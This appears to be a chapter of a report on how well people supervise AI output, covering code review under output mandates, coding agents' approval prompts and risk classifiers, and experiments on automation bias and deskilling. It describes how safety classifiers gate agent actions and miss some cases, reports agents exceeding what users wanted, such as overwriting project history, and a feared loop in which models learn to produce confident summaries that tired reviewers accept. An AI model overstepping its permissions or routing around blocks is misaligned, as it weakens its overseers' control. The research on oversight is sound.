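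At step 5, the reviewer sees the lines added and removed, a description, test results and comments from other reviewers, some of them automated. She can take her time, because the change doesn't reach customers until somebody merges it. But she usually doesn't see what else the agent did. If it emptied the live accounts at step 3, the two edited files would look the same. Conversely, approving every command doesn't establish that the new due dates are right.

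### One team's week

The time a team spends on code review is the number of pull requests multiplied by the average time each review takes. Suppose a team of eight developers submits 40 pull requests a week and spends 45 minutes reviewing each. Review then takes 30 hours a week, or nearly four hours per developer. If agents double the number of pull requests and each review still takes 45 minutes, the total rises to 60 hours, or seven and a half hours per developer.

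| Situation | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 40 × 45 minutes | 30 |
| Double output, same care | 80 × 45 minutes | 60 |
| Double output, same hours | 80 × 22.5 minutes | 30 |
| Double output, review by risk | 24 × 45 minutes and 36 × 20 minutes | 30 |

If the team works the same hours and reviews as carefully as before, it gets through 40 of the 80 pull requests each week and the queue grows by 40. After four weeks, 160 changes are waiting, which would take the team another four weeks to review. The queue grows faster if agents' changes take longer to read. If they are larger and need an hour each, the team needs 80 hours a week to review them all.

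More reviewers would close the gap, but they would need to know the code. Automated tests save time only on the parts of a review they can replace. If tests cut 15 minutes from each 45-minute review, 80 reviews still take 40 hours.

The last row of the table shows *selective review*. The team gives the full 45 minutes to 24 changes that affect payments, logins or stored data, and 20 minutes to 32 ordinary ones. It merges the other 24, such as corrections to help pages, after automated tests alone, but a person checks a random 4 of them to find out whether the group really is low-risk.

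The team should sort changes by the harm a fault could do, not by length, since a one-line mistake can let anyone log in. Chow's rule for mail follows the same reasoning. If a change has a 2% chance of a serious fault and an hour's review costs $100, the review pays for itself when the fault would cost more than $5,000, assuming the reviewer always finds it. If she finds only half of such faults, the threshold rises to $10,000.

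### A mandate to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

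The announcement had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of AI's effect is uncertain. The main estimate of its effect on output, which compares colleagues within the same month, is a factor of 1.46. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so there was little sign that developers had reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

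The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The table starts from 100 pull requests and combines this growth with the shares that He and colleagues report.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
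| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Such approvals aren't necessarily careless, because the reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong.

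Reviewers did check the agents' work. Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

### Why flat revert rates don't prove unchanged quality

The company's merge rate stayed nearly flat, slipping from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that *revert*, or undo, an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality here, because less demanding review would also keep it high. The revert rate is better, but it counts only faults that somebody notices. In this made-up example, code gets worse and people also find fewer of the faults:

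| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Changes with a serious fault | 50 (5%) | 248 (8%) |
| Faulty changes that people find and revert | 20 (40% of them) | 62 (25% of them) |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty changes that remain | 30 | 186 |

Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. This is weak evidence because they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same file, and the test missed fixes by other people. Code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only after a year or more, and AI-written code rose most steeply in the last months of the study. The researchers claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

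They advise companies to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

The company was unusually favourable to AI, but public code shows a similar pattern in places. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

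### More code, few more releases

The mandate counted pull requests, which are still some steps away from a product that customers can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several stages of development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers made 180% more *commits*, which are saved bundles of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

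The interactive agents, which work while the developer watches, had the most uneven effect, increasing lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

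[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ is how easily that output can replace human effort. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, doubling the supply of pull requests raises the next stage's output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because the stage still needs human effort.

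The study doesn't show how much of the bottleneck is code review and how much is other work, such as testing a product, deciding what users want and preparing the release. The 30% figure also leaves out agents that work unattended. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for these agents because the agents can't publish a release directly. Still, a company that doubles its pull requests can't assume that its customers receive twice as much.

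### How often users approve

Approval prompts interrupt developers in the middle of a task, whereas reviewers of pull requests can choose when to read them. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many people approve by reflex.

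A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. An automated reviewer at OpenAI, for which boredom is not a plausible explanation, approved 99.1% of the requests it received in a sample from March 2026. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that agents present, but this may only be because they want something different, which is rarely a reason to reject a shell command.

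Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because the right answer was known. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, without letting anything dangerous run. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

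Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles alert fatigue in hospitals, although people who had reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers with a live database at stake might refuse more. Anthropic also sells the automated check, and its comparison gives no figure for harmless commands that the check blocked.

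A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

### What replaced some of the prompts

Instead of asking the user to approve actions, a system can limit what the agent can do. A *sandbox* is an environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. As Anthropic describes it, the user sets these boundaries in advance, and the agent works freely inside them. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but an agent that has to publish a website or change a live database needs access outside the sandbox.

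Claude Code's auto mode instead sorts actions by risk into three tiers:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, or anything the user's narrow rules allow | Runs without a check |
| Editing files inside the project | Runs without a check, because the developer can inspect and undo the edits later |
| Shell commands, web access, and changes outside the project | A second model allows or blocks the action |

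The second model, called a *classifier*, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The system withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders them.

Anthropic tested this arrangement on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

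Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier blocks about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so 17% of its blocks are correct (its positive predictive value). A nurse would soon lose patience with alarms that were wrong this often, but here the agent receives most of the false alarms and looks for another way to do the task. The system returns the decision to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

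OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for Codex. When Codex tries to act outside its sandbox, a separate agent can decide in the user's place whether to allow it. If that agent refuses, Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The new default affects who is responsible for a mistake. If a user approves a destructive command after fifty harmless ones, the log records her consent, which puts her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If the classifier allows the command, more of the responsibility falls on the developer that wrote its rules and on the deployer, whose administrators can add stricter rules or turn the mode off.

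### Can people stay fit to supervise?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the trouble goes deeper than too many prompts, because supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. In outline, their argument is this:

1. The user has to get her own work done and check the agent at the same time.
2. The agent produces more plans, commands and messages than she can follow. She falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.
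3. She writes less code herself, so her skills fade and she loses track of how the program works.
4. She is therefore least prepared when a rare and serious mistake needs her. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.
5. If the agent's developer treats her approvals as a sign of success in training, the next model may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept.

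The evidence is strongest for the second step, which is consistent with the silent approvals in He and colleagues' study and the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers. But both results could reflect overload and fatigue, which a lighter workload or a break would relieve, rather than the lasting loss of skill in the third step. Researchers have measured such a loss in some other kinds of work. The fifth step is a plausible feedback loop that nobody has yet demonstrated in coding agents.

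Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the workplace:

- The user records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation.
- The agent groups related actions so that she can judge them together, and asks separately only about consequential ones.
- The deployer plants known faults in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and gives those who miss them a break or more training.
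- Reviewers take turns, and regularly do some of the work without AI.
- The person who approves the output doesn't benefit from approving more of it.

The last proposal conflicts with a mandate like the one He and colleagues studied, where reviewers were often under the same pressure to produce pull requests. Planting one fault a week would take only 45 minutes of the eight-person team's review time, and after three months the team could tell whether its reviewers catch most of the faults or hardly any. It would have to make sure nobody merged one. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but concede that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

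Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They partly accept the objection that better explanations and records would solve the problem, but point out that a tired user won't read those closely either. Lumbroso proposes that each important choice come with the condition under which the agent would have chosen differently, so that another person can test it. In the accounting program, the agent might state that it changed the date format because every supplier in the files puts the day first. A reviewer can disprove that by finding one supplier that doesn't.

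### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users may not need to approve each step if they know when to step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving individual actions to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

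This could be better supervision, because a developer who knows the program can focus on the moments that worry her. But the figures don't show whether the interruptions were justified or came in time. Someone who approves nothing in advance has more reasons to interrupt, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more skilled from the start. The strategy also relies on users having knowledge that Mitchell and colleagues expect them to lose. Anthropic itself found that agents do better work for people who understand the subject.

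Being able to interrupt an agent is enough mainly when its actions can be undone. A developer who notices a bad edit ten minutes later can restore the old file. Stopping the agent ten minutes after it has emptied the live accounts or sent a payment doesn't help, so those actions need approval beforehand.

Asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo also gives the user more time to review each request. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, 5 of which are hard to undo. A user who spends three seconds on a prompt for every action spends ten minutes. If she were prompted only for the 5, she could spend two minutes on each in the same time, long enough to check, for example, which database a command will empty.

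## Experiments on people who review model outputs

A reviewer who has more time to check a model's outputs won't necessarily make better decisions than the model, because she can overturn correct outputs as well as fix wrong ones. In daily work, a deployer often can't tell which she did because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers avoid this problem by giving reviewers cases with known answers and choosing in advance which of the model's outputs will be wrong.

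### When review improves on the model

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share f of its correct outputs. After her review, the share of right answers is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

The term a(1 − f) counts the correct outputs that she leaves alone, and (1 − a)c counts the errors that she corrects. The total is higher than a only if

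f/c < (1 − a)/a.

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs and a reviewer who corrects half of the model's errors.

| Model's accuracy | Errors | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs | Share of correct outputs she can overturn before review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 800 | 12.5% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 950 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 990 | 0.5% |

If this reviewer overturns 5% of correct outputs, she raises the accuracy of the 80% model to 86% but lowers that of the 95% model to about 93%. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the 95% model produces fewer errors for her to correct and more correct outputs for her to overturn.

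Automation bias lowers c, because the reviewer accepts errors she could have caught. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, raises f, because the reviewer is reluctant to use an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than her own judgement. Many proposed remedies for automation bias make reviewers more sceptical, which may raise both c and f. With a 95% accurate model, raising c from 50% to 70% corrects 10 more errors in every 1,000 outputs, but the gain disappears if f also rises by more than about one percentage point.

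### What the average experiment found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many experiments. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

The results use Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means average accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

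| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, on decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
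| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the last two rows. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds in photographs, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone. To get from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never overturned a correct output.

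Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If this is right, human review helps most where the model is weakest. A deployer that adds a human reviewer because a model has become very accurate, and therefore important, may gain little from the review.

When the law rules out decisions by the model alone, as it did in the Colorado child-protection trial, the gain over people working alone matters more than the comparison with whichever does better alone, people or the model. That gain was substantial. The comparison with the better of the two may also be less relevant when a deployer doesn't know beforehand which is better.

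### Later studies

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used AI that classifies or predicts, not AI that generates text. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis's studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. This raised the possibility that the loss was disappearing as AI or experimental design improved.

Newer evidence suggests the opposite. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so the estimate of the loss is based on far fewer results than the estimate of the gain. Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically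 significant.

Language-model agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another company check another 30. That model found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but 30 papers are too few to rule out occasional errors, and the researchers call their own checks a sanity check.

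Both analyses suggest that dividing a task may work better than having a person review a complete answer. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without (p = 0.031), though the researchers tested many factors and did not correct for the number of tests. At the invoice company, the model might read the total while the clerk checks whether the chairs arrived, which the model can't detect.

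Research on healthcare appears more positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, most of which reported benefits from people working with AI. However, the studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A benefit can also mean only that clinicians did better with AI than without it. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 healthcare studies and found that clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

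### Experts who keep to their own judgement

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI system used measurements from heart ultrasound scans to identify every severe case that independent assessors had confirmed. Cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases. Their diagnoses changed little when they could see the AI's output, particularly among the most experienced cardiologists.

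The AI had made no errors on these patients, so the cardiologists made the result worse whenever they kept to a different answer. Their caution may have been more reasonable than this suggests, since doctors also have to consider false alarms among other patients. The AI did make their reports faster and more consistent with one another.

When radiologists saw wrong AI categories for mammograms, the most experienced were swayed least. In the heart study, the most experienced doctors also resisted good advice. Experience may therefore make reviewers defer less to advice, whether good or bad, which improves c and worsens f. This also makes officials' override rates hard to interpret.

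### Making people answer first

One widely recommended remedy for automation bias is *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that a person has to think before she can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. The experiment included three forcing designs:

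- Participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- The suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. People in the forcing designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than these participants did, but still followed some that led them to a worse answer than they would have given unaided. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't.

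A trial with doctors and medical students found no such benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first and could then revise it.

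The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first of four blocks to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI. In the other three they did better than the AI, but seeing the failing AI's answers made them less accurate than people working unaided.

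Because every output in the last block was wrong, participants' 58% accuracy there is also the share of errors they corrected. If they corrected errors at the same rate in the first block, they must have overturned about 16% of the correct outputs there. By the formula, overturning more than about 6% was enough for their review to do harm. They were thus too sceptical of the AI when it worked and too trusting when it failed. Because the task was yes-or-no, anyone who noticed that the AI was always wrong in the last block could have scored 100% there by reversing every answer.

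In questioning after the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

The remedy, having participants answer before they saw the AI's answer, did not help. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, a difference of this size could arise by chance (a rough calculation from the published averages gives p ≈ 0.09), so it doesn't show that answering first does harm.

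A loss of confidence may explain this result. Participants who answered first were as accurate before seeing the AI's answers in the later blocks as in the earlier ones, but they became less confident in their own answers. The AI's answers repeatedly differed from theirs, and they had heard that it was 96% accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI, which would make their own answers less useful as a check on it.

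The two experiments differ in other ways that could explain the conflicting results. Buçinca and colleagues combined three forcing designs in their main comparison, and only one of them required participants to answer first. Their participants were lay people choosing food, and their AI did not get worse over time. The heart-sound trial was small. Its blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue could have contributed to the decline. A deployer that wants reviewers to answer first should test this on its own staff before relying on it.

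### Explanations, confidence and feedback

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither displayed confidence nor explanations, which are meant to help reviewers notice a model's errors, made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. Displayed confidence can also fail to reveal errors, because models such as those Jin and colleagues tested can be nearly as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

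Reviewers may benefit more from explanations if they also learn how their cases turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included experiments that told participants the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

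| Experiments with explanations | Results pooled | g against the better of people and AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answers | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Participants did not | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The loss without feedback is well supported. The gain with feedback is less certain, because its interval includes zero and it is based on 24 results. No experiment in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about the studies that gave feedback may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

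Explanations could still plausibly help reviewers catch errors if the reviewers also learn which outputs were wrong. For example, the invoice clerk might see an explanation with each reading, such as "number beside the words 'Total due'". If nobody tells her which readings were wrong, the explanations all look equally good. If she gets the right answers each evening, she may notice that most errors come from invoices with two boxes marked "Total", which gives her a reason to check those invoices more carefully.

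The 2026 meta-analysis did find that AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI gave explanations. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a person who follows an accurate AI more often will do better than she would alone, even if she can't tell its good outputs from its bad ones.

Warning people also seems to make them more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were told that the AI could make mistakes said afterwards that they had detected some, compared with 82% of those who were not told. This is an undemanding measure, however, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24% and 21%). People who followed the AI's biased advice more often also tended to find it more helpful. Given this and the low ratings for cognitive forcing, user satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality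 of review.

### The same wrong mark with a different label

Reviewers may respond to the word "AI" as well as to what the model produces. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so the mark was lenient. They told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI system had. Each teacher then marked the work themselves.

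| Average distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks by less when they thought the marks came from an AI. The paper reports a difference of 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. For overly lenient marks, whether teachers thought the marks came from an AI made no significant difference.

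A list told the teachers which of the five answers were correct, so they didn't need any special skill to find the fair mark. The extra deference to the AI label therefore can't come from uncertainty about the subject. But the list also made the task easier than real marking, where teachers have to judge the answers themselves and may rely on the AI more or less than they did here. Each teacher marked only one piece of work.

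The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues argue that it made a harsh marker seem more competent and responsible. But they also report that teachers rated AI markers as less able than human ones, whether the marks were harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after they had done their own marking, so they may have adjusted their opinion of the marker to fit the marks they had just given.

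The effect was significant among teachers under 51, those with higher degrees and those who felt confident with technology, but not among older or less confident teachers. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they give a deployer no reason to assume that its most technically confident staff will be its best reviewers.

### Loss of skill

If reviewers lose their skills, as Mitchell and colleagues fear developers who supervise agents will, c may fall over the years even if the model and the screen stay the same.

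The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into bowel cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the video while the doctor works. In a study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, and compared colonoscopies that doctors did *without* it in the three months before and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results:

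| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Those in which the doctor found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The drop of 6 percentage points means doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study did not assign anyone at random, and other things may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients. Once the centres had AI, doctors may have used it for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in patients examined without it. The interval is also probably too narrow, because it matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent, although only 19 doctors performed them.

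Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to a marker pointing out suspicious areas, and looked less actively when it was absent. The difference matters to a deployer because a habit of attention might return after a few days of unaided work, while a lost skill would require retraining.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study that directly measured such a loss among clinicians. A smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), suggests that AI can also help people learn. Doctors who had trained with the software had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Both findings could be right, since marks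 on the screen may teach beginners where to look while making experts less likely to search for themselves.

### How a deployer can measure review

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. To apply them, a deployer needs estimates of c, f and the reviewer's unaided accuracy, none of which appears in ordinary records.

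**Planted errors**, like the false debts in the lender's test, give an estimate of c, and outputs known to be right give an estimate of f. Suppose a clerk corrects 28 of 40 planted errors (70%) and overturns 8 of 400 correct outputs (2%). If the model is 95% accurate, the joint accuracy is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.966,

so her review seems to help. But both percentages come from samples. The true c could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%, and review would help even at the bottom of that range. The true f could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, and near the top of that range her review would do slightly more harm than good. Correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so the deployer has to measure f much more precisely than c. It is easy to overlook this and test only whether reviewers catch errors.

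Planted errors must resemble real ones and also be rare. People look harder when they expect to find something, so a test with frequent planted errors would overstate how well reviewers normally do. Even rare planted errors can help keep reviewers attentive. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that a person who checks a system every day and never finds anything wrong will "tune out".

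The share of a reviewer's overrides that were right shows whether the overrides help on balance. To measure it, the deployer asks an expert to decide a sample of the overridden cases without knowing which answer was the model's. On a yes-or-no task where all errors are equally serious, review raises accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right.

If the costs differ, the required share changes. Let M be the cost of the error that a right override prevents and F the cost of the error that a wrong override causes. When a share s of overrides is right, they are worth making if sM > (1 − s)F, and therefore if

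s > F/(M + F).

If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, a radiologist who recalls women against the software's advice needs to be right only about 5% of the time. A deployer that applied the 50% rule to her would wrongly conclude that her overrides do harm. The share of overrides that are right also doesn't count the errors a reviewer misses. A reviewer who makes one obviously correct override a year scores 100% while missing nearly all of the software's errors.

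**Time per case** can show that a review was too quick to be meaningful, like the loan officer's 72 seconds per refusal. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have been waiting for a page to load or answering the phone. Comparing a reviewer's time on difficult and easy cases is more informative. If she spends the same time on both, she probably isn't adjusting her effort.

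Giving reviewers some cases without the model's output, chosen at random as in the Colorado trial, shows how well they do alone. Comparing their results with and without the output tests Schlicker and colleagues' standard that people should do no worse with the AI than without it. Repeating the comparison over several years would also reveal any loss of skill, and the unaided cases give reviewers some practice.

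A reviewer working alone can't be expected to notice that a model is getting worse. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, a doctor who reviews 40 outputs a week will see about 6 errors instead of 2, and she may recognise only half of them. A hospital that handles 4,000 outputs a week will have about 600 errors instead of 200. Schlicker and colleagues therefore argue that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for detecting such failures, because they can see patterns across many cases.

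People may also review model outputs better when their reviewing is measured. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports on a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

Many organisations instead track the **agreement rate**, the share of outputs that reviewers accept, because the software records it automatically, but it is almost useless for judging whether review works. In this made-up example, four reviewers each check 2,000 outputs from a model that is right 95% of the time, so each receives 100 errors.

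| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna finds every error | 95% | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Ben finds most errors | 95% | 62 | 38 | 96.2% |
| Carla rejects every twentieth output without reading it | 95% | 5 | 95 | 90.5% |
| David approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 95% |

Anna, Ben and Carla have the same agreement rate, although Anna's review removes every error and Carla's nearly doubles the number of errors. David has the highest agreement rate and contributes nothing. If the manager set a target of 98% agreement, Anna would have to approve at least 60 outputs she knew were wrong to meet it.
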